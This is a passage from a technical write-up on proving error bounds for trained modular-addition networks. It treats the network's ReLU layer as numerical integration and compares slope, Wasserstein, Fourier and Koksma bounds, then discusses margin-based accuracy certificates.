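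The smallest possible total of mass times distance moved is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It can be hard to compute in general, but any explicit plan gives an upper limit, as Steinerberger (2018) points out in *Wasserstein Distance, Fourier Series and Applications*. The problem is much easier on a circle. *Spherical Sliced-Wasserstein* (2022) describes the solution, which is to cut the circle at the best point, lay it out as a line and match the material in sorted order. Sorting is optimal on a line because two heaps whose paths cross can swap destinations without increasing the total. The sorted rectangles in their best position are therefore an optimal plan.

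An equivalent formula shows how to find the best position. Let F(x) be the total weight of the neurons with phases up to x, measured from any starting point. With an even spread, F(x) would equal x. Hundrieser, Klatt and Munk (2021), in *The Statistics of Circular Optimal Transport*, give a formula that in these units becomes

W₁ = min over α of ∫ |F(x) − x − α| dx,

where the best α is the median value of F(x) − x around the circle. *Wasserstein projection estimators for circular distributions* (2025) notes that the integral is a convex function of α, so a simple binary search finds the minimum.

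The bound is therefore 2 · W₁. For frequency 12, a bound of 0.59 means the weight moves an average distance of 0.047, slightly less than the average gap between neighbouring phases. Hundrieser and colleagues also analyse this distance for random points. For 116 equally weighted phases scattered at random, their result implies an average bound of about 1.6 without folding, which is vacuous and nearly three times the bound for the trained phases.

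The Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem states that W₁ equals the largest integration error that any curve with a slope of at most 1 can have at these nodes, so no smaller bound can be derived from the steepest slope alone. *On a Kantorovich-Rubinstein inequality* (Steinerberger, 2020) applies this to numerical integration and shows that the error is at most the steepest slope multiplied by W₁.

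It follows that some curve with a slope of at most 2 has an error of exactly 2 · W₁ at the trained phases. Any proof that uses only the phases, the weights and the slope limit must also cover that curve, so it cannot give a smaller bound. Folding can give a smaller bound because it also uses the fact that h repeats every half turn. The folded bound is the best possible using only that fact and the slope limit.

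Slope arguments remain attractive because they require little information. For example, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a proof for a whole model that tracks errors by multiplying the error entering each layer by that layer's Lipschitz constant. For the addition network, however, we know the curve exactly, and the slope bound uses almost none of that knowledge.

### What the slope bound discards

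Write G(x) for F(x) − x − α, the surplus of weight that has built up by the point x. Integration by parts gives the exact error:

Σᵢ wᵢ · h(φᵢ) − ∫ h(x) dx = −∫ h′(x) · G(x) dx.

The slope bound replaces h′(x) at every point with 2 or −2, whichever makes the error larger. The worst-case curve is therefore a zigzag with slope 2 or −2 that turns wherever G changes sign.

The real curve changes direction at most eight times in a full turn, but G may change sign dozens of times because it rises sharply at every neuron and falls between neurons. The slope bound adds the sizes of G's positive and negative parts, even though they largely cancel while h is steadily rising. This is the cancellation between dense and thin parts of the circle mentioned earlier. Yip and colleagues tried to capture it by letting the density of the rectangles vary, but found the resulting bounds too crude.

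Some general inequalities use slightly more information about the curve. The Koksma–Hlawka inequality, which Steinerberger uses in the 2018 paper, replaces the steepest slope with the total variation, the total distance the curve climbs and descends in one turn. For h, the total variation is about 6.2 for every input, roughly half of what a constant slope of 2 would allow. But the inequality multiplies it by the largest surplus on the circle instead of the average one. For uneven phases, the largest surplus is usually more than twice the average, so this inequality probably doesn't give a smaller bound. In one dimension, the new inequality in Steinerberger's 2020 paper depends on the average slope, but it contains an unspecified constant and so can't give a numerical bound for a particular layer.

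### A bound from the curve's waves

A more promising approach is to write the curve as a sum of waves,

h(φ) = Σₘ cₘ · e^{imφ},

where m runs over all whole numbers and e^{imφ} is a compact way of writing a cosine and a sine of mφ together. The numbers cₘ are the curve's Fourier coefficients. Adding up the neurons' contributions wave by wave gives

Σᵢ wᵢ · h(φᵢ) = Σₘ cₘ · Sₘ, where Sₘ = Σᵢ wᵢ · e^{imφᵢ}.

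The Sₘ are called exponential sums. For m = 0, the sum S₀ is just the total weight, 2π, and c₀ · 2π is the integral of h. Everything else is error:

error = Σ cₘ · Sₘ, taken over all m except 0.

This is a standard tool. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use it for evenly spaced nodes, and *The Exponentially Convergent Trapezoidal Rule* (Trefethen and Weideman, 2014) reviews the theory for that case. It suits the addition network because it separates the inputs from the trained phases. The inputs affect only the coefficients cₘ, while the phases and weights determine the sums Sₘ.

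To get a bound for every input, we need limits on the coefficients. The absolute value of a cosine has the known expansion

|cos θ| = 2/π + (4/π) · (cos 2θ/3 − cos 4θ/15 + cos 6θ/35 − …).

Multiplying this by cos(t + 2φ) moves each wave up and down by two places, which leaves only even values of m. Taking the largest possible size of each coefficient, and writing Eₘ for |Sₘ|/2π, we obtain

|error| ≤ 4.27 E₂ + 1.45 E₄ + 0.33 E₆ + 0.15 E₈ + …

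Each Eₘ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the phases are from balancing at wave m. Odd waves never appear, so this form already includes the benefit of folding.

The series is infinite, but its coefficients shrink quickly and add up to 6.67. Because no Eₘ can exceed 1, the terms beyond m = 100 add at most 0.04 in total. A proof could therefore compute the first 50 even sums exactly and add 0.04 for the rest. For 116 neurons that means about 5,800 terms, and with a fixed cutoff the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

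How much tighter the bound would be depends on the trained phases. If every Eₘ were 0.01, the series would sum to 0.067, or 8 per cent of the average integral. For 116 random phases, it would average about 0.55, compared with about 0.8 for the folded slope bound. For 116 evenly spaced phases, the sums are zero unless m is a multiple of 116, so the bound falls to about 0.001, compared with 0.17 from the slope argument.

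E₂ and E₄ account for about 86 per cent of the total coefficient in this bound, so it is encouraging that the corresponding averages were close to zero in the network that He and colleagues trained. They used the averages as evidence that the phases were balanced, but did not derive an error bound from them. Yip and colleagues do not report the averages for the network modulo 59, and no later work seems to have done so.

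With a tighter integration bound, the phase mismatch would become the larger problem. For frequency 12 it contributes 0.14, twice the hypothetical 0.067. The same expansion can handle the mismatch too. We can keep each trained output phase ψᵢ, rather than replacing it with 2φᵢ and adding the difference to the error bound, and compute sums of the form Σᵢ wᵢ · e^{i(mφᵢ ± ψᵢ)} for even m. Small mismatches in opposite directions then largely cancel, whereas the present bound adds up their sizes.

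## How smoothness and width change the error

A priori theory predicts the error that n neurons would have if they were evenly spaced, regardless of where training put them, and how fast that error falls as n grows. For the addition network, this separates two possible causes of error, the kink in the ReLU and the uneven spacing of the phases.

### Evenly spaced neurons

If n neurons have evenly spaced phases and equal weights, the rectangle bound for the curve from the last section, h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| · cos(t + 2φ), is 2π²/n. Doubling the number of neurons therefore halves the bound.

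The exact error falls faster. A wave that completes n cycles in a full turn has the same value at all n nodes, so the sum treats it as a constant. The same goes for waves with 2n cycles, 3n cycles and so on, while every other wave cancels exactly. This effect is known as aliasing. As Trefethen and Weideman show, the error is therefore 2π times the sum of the curve's Fourier coefficients at the non-zero multiples of n. For even n, the worst case follows in four steps:

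1. In the expansion of |cos θ| given earlier, the coefficient at an even wave m has size 2/(π(m² − 1)).
2. Multiplying by cos(t + 2φ) makes cₘ at most half the sum of the coefficients two places below and two places above. For large m, that is about 2/(πm²).
3. The waves n and −n together contribute at most 2π · 2 · 2/(πn²) = 8/n².
4. The waves 2n and −2n add up to a quarter as much, the next pair a ninth, and so on. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the total is about 4π²/(3n²), or 13.2/n².

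The error reaches this size when c is the right answer and the curve's kinks fall exactly on nodes, because all the contributions then have the same sign.

The Euler–Maclaurin formula, a standard expansion of quadrature error that Trefethen and Weideman also review, gives the same result. For a smooth piece of curve, its leading term is the squared gap between nodes, divided by 12, times the difference in slope between the two ends of the piece. Our curve has two kinks, and the slope changes by 2 at each, so the error is (2π/n)² · 4/12 = 4π²/(3n²).

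For 116 neurons this is the 0.001 given earlier, about 170 times smaller than the slope bound of 0.17. Doubling the number of neurons now divides the error by four. An odd number of neurons reduces the error further because the curve contains only waves with an even number of cycles. With 117 nodes, the first of these waves to have the same value at every node has 234 cycles, and the worst error is about 0.00024.

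The ReLU curve has half the error of the absolute-value curve because ReLU is the average of a linear function and its absolute value, and four or more evenly spaced nodes integrate the linear part exactly. In the earlier example with eight neurons, which had a kink on a node, the total was 0.785 and the integral is 0.667, an error of 0.119. Half of 13.2/n² is 0.103 for n = 8, which is close for so few neurons.

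### The kink costs less than the spacing

Squaring has no kink, so the squaring neurons in the network that Gromov built by hand show what the kink costs. Writing θ for s + φ and β for t − 2s, the curve becomes

cos²θ · cos(2θ + β) = ¼ cos β + ½ cos(2θ + β) + ¼ cos(4θ + β).

Only the first term contributes to the integral. No wave has more than four cycles, so five or more evenly spaced nodes give the integral exactly. Three also work, because neither 2 nor 4 is a multiple of 3. Making a layer of such neurons wider would not reduce the integration error, which is already zero.

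*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a related theorem by Morwani and colleagues about squaring networks with at least 4(P − 1) neurons, where P is the modulus. In every such network with the largest possible margin (the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong one), each neuron's weights are pure cosines of one frequency, and its output phase is the sum of its two input phases. There are (P − 1)/2 frequencies, so the required width is eight neurons per frequency.

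In the trained network modulo 59, the group for frequency 12 has roughly 116 neurons and a measured error of about 0.04. If the neurons' phases were evenly spaced, the kink would cause an error of at most 0.001, so nearly all of the measured error must come from how training placed and weighted the phases.

Replacing the ReLU with a smoother function would not remove that error. If every imbalance Eₘ from the last section were 0.01, the wave bound for the absolute-value curve would be 5 per cent of the largest integral. The same calculation for squares still gives 3 per cent, because that curve also contains the waves with two and four cycles, which matter most. Even spacing would cut the bound for the absolute value to 0.07 per cent.

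Random phases lead to a similar conclusion. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Anand Swaroop proved that ReLU layers with random phases become accurate in the limit, and also measured how wide they have to be. With cosine weights, random phases and modulus 97, a network of 64 squaring neurons answered 95.6 per cent of pairs correctly, while one of 64 ReLU neurons answered 36.5 per cent correctly. The ReLU network needed 192 neurons to reach 92.2 per cent.

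Most of this effect comes from the linear half of the ReLU rather than its kink, because the linear half adds noise without adding anything to the average. Swaroop divides a neuron's average contribution to the right answer's score by the standard deviation of that contribution, and gets 0.281 for ReLU, 0.485 for squaring, and 0.413 for the absolute value, which also has a kink. The number of neurons needed for a given accuracy should be roughly proportional to one over the square of this ratio. By that estimate, ReLU needs three times as many neurons as squaring, which fits the measured accuracies, and the absolute value needs only 1.4 times as many.

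### Moving the nodes

*Trigonometric Interpolation and Quadrature in Perturbed Points* (Austin and Trefethen, 2016) studies what happens when evenly spaced nodes each move by up to a fraction α of the gap between them, with α below one half. It recomputes the weights by fitting a sum of sines and cosines through the values at the new nodes and integrating the fit.

For a curve with two continuous derivatives, the error provably still goes to zero as nodes are added. For a curve that is only continuous with a bounded slope, like ours, the proved rate is n^(4α−1), which shrinks only if α is below one quarter. The conjectured rate, based on experiments, is n^(2α−1), which would shrink for every α below one half.

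The addition network meets neither condition. Its phases are probably too irregular for the theorem, since evening out the weight means moving it by almost a whole gap on average. Its weights also come directly from training and were not recomputed to suit the nodes.

A smooth curve gives very little protection against nodes whose weights do not match their positions, as an example from Trefethen and Weideman shows. They integrate e^(cos θ) around the circle with 12 evenly spaced nodes, 0.52 apart, and get an error of 6.5 × 10⁻¹². They then move three of the nodes by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 and recompute the weights. The error rises to about 10⁻⁶, which is still small. If the weights had stayed equal, the error would have been above 0.05.

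### Smooth neurons

Many language models use smooth neuron functions such as SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), usually in gated layers. SiLU approaches ReLU for large inputs of either sign but rounds off ReLU's corner at zero. For smooth functions like SiLU, the error with evenly spaced nodes falls exponentially.

The rate depends on what happens when the angle becomes a complex number. Suppose the curve has no singularity, meaning no point where it becomes infinite or stops being smooth, within a distance a above or below the real line. Trefethen and Weideman prove that the error with n nodes is then at most

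4πM/(eᵃⁿ − 1),

where M is the largest size of the curve within that strip. The reason is again aliasing. A curve that is smooth in a wide strip has Fourier coefficients that shrink like e^(−am), so almost nothing is left by the time m reaches n.

This bound can be much tighter than one based on slope. For e^(cos θ) with ten nodes, it gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, about eight times the actual error of 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. Each extra node adds roughly one correct digit.

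SiLU becomes infinite where e⁻ˣ = −1, and the nearest such points are x = iπ and x = −iπ. If a neuron's input is A · cos θ, it reaches these values at a height of

a = arcsinh(π/A)

above or below the real line. The amplitude A therefore sets the rate. With A = 1, the height is 1.86 and each extra node divides the error by about 6.4. With A = 100, the height is only 0.031. Each extra node then removes about 3 per cent of the error, and a tenfold improvement takes 73 more nodes.

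SiLU is also the sum of a linear term, x/2, and a nonlinear term, (x/2) · tanh(x/2). Evenly spaced nodes again integrate the linear term exactly. The table gives the worst error in integrating the nonlinear term with different numbers of neurons, as a percentage of the largest value of that term's integral. The first two columns of percentages are for the absolute value.

| Neurons | Slope bound, absolute value | Error, absolute value | Error, SiLU with A = 100 | Error, SiLU with A = 1 |
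|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 185% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 0.05% |
| 16 | 93% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ % |
| 116 | 13% | 0.07% | 0.03% | below 10⁻⁸⁸ % |
| 232 | 6.4% | 0.02% | 0.0008% | below 10⁻¹⁸⁰ % |

With large weights, the smooth neuron behaves almost exactly like the kinked one until there are enough nodes to sample the rounded corner. At A = 100, SiLU differs noticeably from ReLU only within a few hundredths of a radian of where the input crosses zero. Sixteen nodes are 0.39 radians apart, so they mostly miss this region. The exponential rate starts to help once n is well above A/π, which is about 32 here.

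A smooth neuron function does not by itself guarantee a small integration error, because the error also depends on the size of the weights. The pizza method adds a complication because A includes the factor cos(k(a − b)/2). With ReLU, this factor moves outside the function, so a single integral serves all pairs. SiLU does not allow this, since SiLU(mx) is not m · SiLU(x). Each value of a − b then has its own curve, integral and rate, and a certificate would have to cover all of them.

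### Square-wave weights

Some trained networks have curves rougher than a kink. In the work mentioned above, Swaroop trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons to add modulo 97, from 15 random starting points. Each network saw 30 per cent of the 9,409 pairs during training. The networks trained on correct labels answered 99.98 per cent of the remaining pairs correctly.

The neurons' input weights looked like square waves. As a ran from 0 to 96, a typical neuron's weight for a stayed near one positive level, then switched to a negative level of similar size, with intermediate values only around the switch. Among the neurons with a clear frequency, the output phase was still almost exactly the sum of the two input phases, with a correlation of 0.9986.

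Swaroop's best evidence for the square shape is the share of input weights that lie within 10 per cent of the upper or lower level. This share was 68 per cent for ReLU and 38 to 43 per cent for SiLU, tanh and GELU (another smooth function), compared with about 30 per cent for a pure cosine and 100 per cent for a perfect square wave. The waves are not perfectly square, however. In an ideal square wave, the component at three times the main frequency is a third as strong as the main component, but in the widest trained networks this ratio reached only 0.22.

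Accuracy does not show whether square waves or cosines describe the input weights better. Swaroop replaced all the weights of the trained networks with ideal waves, keeping only the frequencies and phases. The networks were 99.92 per cent accurate with square input weights and 99.96 per cent accurate with cosines.

Other networks trained on the same task do not have this shape. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* models neurons as cosines and reports that this model fits many architectures. In the network modulo 59, Yip and colleagues found that a single cosine wave explains more than 96 per cent of the variation in most neurons' inputs, whereas it would explain 81 per cent of the variation in a perfect square wave. Their network differs from Swaroop's in having a trained embedding between the numbers and the neurons, and in being trained with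 a much weaker penalty on large weights (0.01 against 1.0). Either difference might explain the contrast, but no experiment seems to have tested them separately.

### What a jump does to the proofs

To see how square waves would affect a certificate, suppose the neurons in our running example had square-wave input weights with levels of 1 and −1. For a given pair, a neuron receives 1 if both of its weights are positive. Otherwise it receives 0 or −1, and the ReLU outputs 0. The curve is then cos(t + 2φ) on one arc of the circle and zero elsewhere, and it can jump by as much as 1 at each end of the arc.

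A jump has no finite slope, so the rectangle bound and its restatement as a Wasserstein distance both fail. Jumps can also violate the infinite-width lens's requirement that neighbouring neurons behave alike on every input. Two neurons on either side of a jump can differ by its full height, however close their phases are.

The wave bound fails instead because the Fourier coefficients of a curve with a jump shrink only like 1/m. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so one can no longer compute the first 50 terms and add a small allowance for the rest. The correction for mismatched output phases still applies because it depends only on the slope of the output cosine.

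Koksma's inequality, named after the Dutch mathematician Jurjen Koksma, still applies. It is the one-dimensional form of the Koksma–Hlawka inequality from the last section, and it follows from the exact formula for the error if we replace the surplus G everywhere by its largest size:

|error| ≤ (total variation of the curve) × (largest surplus of weight).

Koksma's inequality bounds the error by the curve's total variation times a factor that is π/n for n evenly spaced nodes. A jump adds its height to the total variation. The square-wave curve has a total variation of at most 6, with up to 1 from each of its two jumps and up to 4 from the cosine between them. With 116 evenly spaced nodes, the error is therefore at most 0.16, where the integral can be as large as 1. This bound is almost the same as the 0.17 that the slope argument gives for the kinked curve.

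The actual errors of the two curves differ much more. Depending on where the ends of the arc fall between nodes, the sum can count almost one node too many or too few, so the error can reach about 2π/n. With 116 nodes, that is 0.054, about 55 times the worst error of the kinked curve. Doubling the number of nodes only halves this maximum error.

Real weights pass through a few intermediate values, so they have a steep ramp instead of a jump. The slope bound is then finite but of little use, because it doubles each time the ramp's width halves. Total variation does not change as the ramp narrows, so Koksma's inequality is the safer choice for such a layer.

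Koksma's inequality gives a weaker bound when the nodes are uneven. For the trained phases of frequency 12, the average surplus is 0.047. If the largest surplus were two or three times that, the inequality would give an error bound between 0.56 and 0.85 for the square-wave curve. Such a bound would be barely informative, because the integral is never larger than 1.

Swaroop's networks have a more basic problem for this kind of certificate, which is that they have too few neurons per frequency. About 233 of the 256 neurons had a clear frequency, and they were spread over all 48 possible frequencies, or around five per frequency. Even if each neuron had a single phase, the curve were kinked and the spacing were perfect, the slope bound for five nodes would be 3.9, nearly three times the largest integral. These neurons also have separate phases for a and b, so the five nodes would have to cover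 a two-dimensional range. The errors of the different frequencies presumably cancel in the final scores, but a bound computed one frequency at a time does not account for that.

The certificate therefore depends on the number of neurons per frequency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that networks with a single hidden layer and no embedding use all the available frequencies, while those with a trained embedding or an extra layer use far fewer. The network modulo 59 has an embedding and divides its 512 neurons among only four frequencies, which is a large part of why its bounds are non-vacuous.

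### Approximation theorems

Many theorems already relate a network's size to its error. Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that a layer of n neurons can approximate any function in a broad class with a mean squared error that falls in proportion to 1/n, however many inputs the function has. In 2017, Dmitry Yarotsky showed that deep ReLU networks with W weights can approximate any function with r derivatives and d inputs to within about W^(−r/d), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Smoother functions therefore need fewer weights for the same error, much as smoother curves need fewer nodes.

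These theorems prove only that a good network exists. Barron's proof uses the sampling argument described earlier to show that some finite selection of neurons approximates the target function well. Yarotsky constructs the network explicitly, starting with an approximation of x² made from zigzags. Neither proof deals with training, so the theorems don't certify the error of a trained network.

In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) prove that two neurons are enough to add numbers modulo p if each neuron applies a sine and can add a constant to its input. One neuron computes the sine of 2π/p times the sum of the inputs, and the other computes the cosine. The output weights combine the two into a score for each candidate c, which is highest when c is the right answer. This works for any number of inputs. With p = 59, however, the right answer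 scores less than 0.006 above the nearest wrong answers on a scale from −1 to 1, so small errors in the weights could easily make the network choose a wrong answer.

Huang and Li warn that being able to represent a function does not guarantee learning it. They cite a classic example in which a rule labels each whole number x by the sign of sin(ax). Adjusting the single number a can make this rule reproduce any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of numbers, so a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the rule will be right on other inputs.

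Swaroop's experiments with wrong labels show that training can fail to find an accurate network even when one of the same size exists. When 30 per cent of the training labels were wrong, the trained networks answered only 0.4 per cent of the unseen pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then measured each neuron's frequency and phases and replaced its weights with ideal waves, square for the inputs and cosine for the outputs. The resulting networks answered 95.8 per cent correctly, so the trained weights contained most of the information needed to construct an accurate network. An approximation theorem for networks with 256 neurons applies equally to the trained networks and the reconstructed ones.

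Impossibility theorems hold for every network of the stated kind, trained or not. Huang and Li prove one for ReLU networks that have no bias terms and use the same input weights for every position in the list of numbers to be added. To add m numbers modulo p without error, such a network needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons. For 10,000 numbers modulo 59, that is 163 neurons. They also prove that no such network, however wide, can be exact for two list lengths unless the lengths differ by a multiple of p. With these results, we can certify that a trained network must fail on some input, even if we haven't inspected its weights.

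## From a bounded layer to a guaranteed answer

Each bound so far covers one frequency group, but the network's scores combine four groups with several smaller terms that the integral leaves out. To guarantee an answer, a proof has to bound the total error in the scores and show that it is too small to make a wrong candidate outscore the right one.

### What the integral leaves out

The integral describes an ideal layer, in which each neuron's input is a single wave and its output phase is exactly twice its input phase. The real layer departs from this in several ways, and a full certificate must bound each one. Yip and colleagues proved bounds for the first two terms in this table.

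| Term | What exists for the network modulo 59 |
|---|---|
| Quadrature error in the absolute-value half of the ReLU | A bound for every input |
| Mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase | A bound for every input |
| Linear half of the ReLU | An exact method of calculation, but no cheap bound |
| Secondary frequencies in the input weights | An ideal formula, but no bound on departures from it |
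| Biases and other small inputs to the ReLUs | Future work |
| Path around the layer | A measurement, with the bound left as future work |
| Weights that fit no pattern | Future work |

The exact method for the linear half is the 59 × 59 table described earlier. Filling it in takes about 1.8 million multiplications, far fewer than the 228 million operations of a full check but well above the roughly 69,000 that Yip and colleagues aim for.

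A transformer adds each layer's output to its input, so part of the signal goes around the MLP and reaches the scores directly. In most of the networks that Yip and colleagues trained, this part causes less than 3 per cent of the variance in the scores. Variance is a squared quantity, however, so a term with 3 per cent of the variance is typically about 17 per cent as large as the scores' own variation, and it can be larger on the worst input.

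The same arithmetic makes the patternless weights hard to bound. Suppose that 4 per cent of the variation in each neuron's input lies outside its main wave. If the main wave has an amplitude of 1, the leftover is typically about 0.14. A simple proof would have to allow for every neuron in the group being wrong by that much in the same direction. With weights that add up to 2π, the possible error is about 0.9, which is more than the integral for the whole ReLU can ever be (2/3). A crude bound on the leftovers alone would therefore be vacuous, even though the ideal formula describes nearly all of each neuron's input.

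Yip and colleagues outline a way to handle all these terms together. They would write every weight matrix as an ideal matrix plus noise and multiply out the result, so that the scores become the ideal scores plus one large noise term. They would then ask how tight a worst-case bound they could prove on that noise with a given amount of computation, and how large the noise actually gets.

### Secondary frequencies

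One of the leftover terms followed a pattern of its own. Yip and colleagues noticed it when they compared the network's scores with the pizza formula, which the integral predicts, and the clock formula, which lacks the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. The clock formula unexpectedly fitted better, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for the pizza formula.

They then repeated the comparison using only the absolute-value half of the ReLU. The pizza formula had an R² of 0.99 and the clock formula 0.85. The integral was therefore accurate for the half of the ReLU it describes, and the linear half had made the total look more like the clock.

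The cause is a second, smaller wave in each neuron's input weights. It has twice the neuron's main frequency, and its phase is about 2φ + π, where φ is the phase of the main wave. If the main frequency is 12, the second wave has frequency 24. If the main frequency is 22, the second wave has frequency 15, because waves of frequency 44 and 15 take the same values at whole numbers modulo 59. In the 100 networks with matching frequencies, about 84 per cent of neurons have their second-largest wave at double the main frequency.

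The linear half only multiplies input weights by output weights, so we can work out what this wave does. The main input wave contributes nothing on average, as before. But the secondary wave has 2φ in its phase, like the output wave, so their product does not cancel. For the input a, the average is

−½ cos k(c − 2a).

Adding the same term for b gives

−½ [cos k(c − 2a) + cos k(c − 2b)] = −cos k(a − b) · cos k(a + b − c).

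The left side shows that the linear half treats a and b separately, lowering the scores of candidates near 2a and near 2b. This helps most where the pizza method is weakest, on pairs at opposite sides of the circle. In the earlier clock example, the pizza method could not distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Doubling 1 or 7 gives 2 o'clock, so the linear half lowers the scores around 2 and favours the opposite side of the clock, 8, which is the right answer. Doubling 2 or 8 gives 4 o'clock, so it favours 10, which is also right.

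When a and b are close together, the right answer is close to 2a and 2b, so the linear half lowers its score. The right answer still scores highest because these pairs have the strongest pizza scores.

Together, the two halves multiply cos k(a + b − c) by

C · |cos(k(a − b)/2)| + D · cos k(a − b),

where D is negative. The fitted values that Yip and colleagues give include 15.1, 12.1 and 11.2 for C, and −3.9 and −3.3 for D. With round values of 12 and −3, the multiplier is 9 when a equals b and 3 when they are exactly opposite. Without the linear half it would run from 12 down to 0. The combined multiplier varies much less from pair to pair, which is why the clock formula fits so well. (When Yip and colleagues expand this expression in an appendix, they square D by mistake in one term. That term then seems to raise every right answer's score, when it actually lowers the scores of close pairs.)

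The secondary wave is small. An amplitude only about 0.11 times that of the main wave is enough to make D a quarter of the size of C, and a wave of that size accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the variation in a neuron's input. An account that explains 96 per cent of the input can therefore still omit a component that determines how the network handles its hardest pairs.

Yip and colleagues also put the secondary wave and a constant bias inside the ReLU, repeated the integration, and still got cos k(a + b − c) times a factor that depends only on a − b. The score therefore peaks at the right answer whenever that factor is positive. This assumes that all neurons in a group share one secondary amplitude and one bias. Real neurons differ, and nobody seems to have bounded the effect. Because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, one could bound it by adding up each neuron's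 departure from the group's average, multiplied by its weight, although this would again ignore cancellation.

### The margin test

Suppose we have a limit on the error in every score. The margin test checks whether the right answer's margin in the ideal network is larger than these errors could erase. If it is, the real network must also choose the right answer.

The following simplified calculation for the network modulo 59 assumes that the four frequencies have equal amplitudes. It uses only the absolute-value half of the ReLU, again without its factor of ½, and ignores the last five rows of the table above.

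Take a wrong candidate that is off by d. At the right answer, cos k(a + b − c) is 1, and at the wrong one it is cos kd. The integral is 4/3 times this cosine, and 1 − cos kd equals 2 sin²(kd/2), so the margin over that candidate is

Σ |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · (8/3) · sin²(kd/2),

summed over the four frequencies.

To find the possible error, write εₖ for the proved bound on the error of frequency k. Both scores can be wrong, so the gap between them could be wrong by 2εₖ. We can do better, because the two scores use the same neurons. Subtracting one output cosine from the other gives a single cosine of the same kind, multiplied by 2 sin(kd/2). The bound for one score therefore applies to the difference, after multiplying by that factor, and the possible error is

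2 · Σ |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · |sin(kd/2)| · εₖ.

The folded totals for frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 were 0.59, 0.41, 0.46 and 0.40. For example, with 5 + 1 = 6 and the wrong candidate 26, a − b is 4 and d is 20.

| Frequency | Size of cos(k(a − b)/2) | Size of sin(kd/2) | Margin | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.833 | 0.211 | 0.099 | 0.208 |
| 18 | 0.770 | 0.314 | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| 21 | 0.237 | 0.364 | 0.084 | 0.080 |
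| 22 | 0.027 | 0.991 | 0.070 | 0.021 |
| Total | | | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The possible error is larger than the margin, so the test does not certify that the network ranks 6 above 26. The test fails because the bounds are loose. The network answers 5 + 1 correctly, and errors of the size Yip and colleagues measured would total only about 0.06 here.

This candidate is hard to rule out because 6 and 26 are only 24° to 43° apart on three of the four circles. The margin shrinks with the square of sin(kd/2), while the possible error shrinks only in proportion to sin(kd/2), so nearby candidates are the hardest to exclude. The remaining circle, for frequency 22, contributes almost nothing because 5 and 1 are almost exactly opposite each other on it. Otherwise, the 165° between 6 and 26 on that circle would normally be enough to rule out the candidate.

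Most pairs do much better. If a equals b, every cosine in the second column becomes 1, and for d = 20 the margin is 3.36 against a possible error of 1.63. Of all 3,481 pairs, 3,363 (96.6 per cent) pass the same test against every wrong candidate. The 118 that fail are the pairs where a and b differ by 4 modulo 59, and they fail only against the two candidates that are 20 away from the right answer. The closest pass has a margin of 0.58 against a possible error of 0.54.

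This percentage is not a certified accuracy for the real network, and adding the missing terms could move it either way. Suppose we include the secondary waves, with D a quarter the size of C at every frequency. For 5 + 1 against 26, the margin rises to about 1.1, because the linear half helps the nearly opposite pair on frequency 22. The possible error also rises, to about 0.8, because the secondary wave makes the curve steeper and the curve no longer repeats every half turn, so we have to use the larger bounds for the full circle. The pair now passes because its margin is larger than the possible error.

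However, when a equals b and the candidate is 19 away, the same change lowers the margin from 2.8 to about 2.1 and raises the possible error from 1.8 to about 2.6, so a comparison that passed before now fails. The biases, the path around the layer and the patternless weights would add further error.

### A complete certificate for a related task

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) carries out the margin test with every term included, but for a different kind of network. Given two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects, these networks have to name the reordering that results from doing one after the other. This task and modular addition are both group operations. The networks have one layer of ReLU neurons, much like the addition network's MLP.

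One earlier research team held that the neurons in these networks multiply matrices that represent the reorderings. Another held that each neuron responds to certain subsets of reorderings, called cosets. Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both teams' observations. In a typical case, a group of neurons uses five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each reordering rearranges these points. The group has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

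Their proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an ideal network from the trained one.
2. Find a lower limit on the ideal network's margin for each pair of inputs.
3. Find an upper limit on how far the real scores can differ from the ideal ones in a way that reduces that margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger. Their share is a guaranteed accuracy.

Step 3 compares the ideal network with the complete trained one, so it leaves no term out. If the explanation misses something, the difference between the two networks grows and the guarantee gets weaker.

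Step 2 takes little computation because the ideal network's scores are symmetric. They depend only on how a candidate relates to the right answer, so the margin is the same for every pair, and running the network once is enough to find it. The addition network's pizza scores lack this symmetry because of the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, so the calculation above had to go through the different values of a − b.

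Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on this task. The proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent, while the true average was 100 per cent. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks (at least 95 per cent for 45 of them) and zero for most of the rest. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all the neurons in a group varied. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of points. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum by numerical integration, as the addition network does. The average guarantee for the 55 networks without such departures was 91.7 per cent.

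Wu and colleagues also tried to build a proof from the coset explanation alone, but it guaranteed 0 per cent for every network. In the example they plot, the ideal margins were positive, but the possible errors were far larger. They note that a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but caution that a vacuous one may only mean that someone translated a sound explanation into a wasteful proof. The same caution applies to the addition network, where the measured errors are small but the bounds are large.

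### Proof length against tightness

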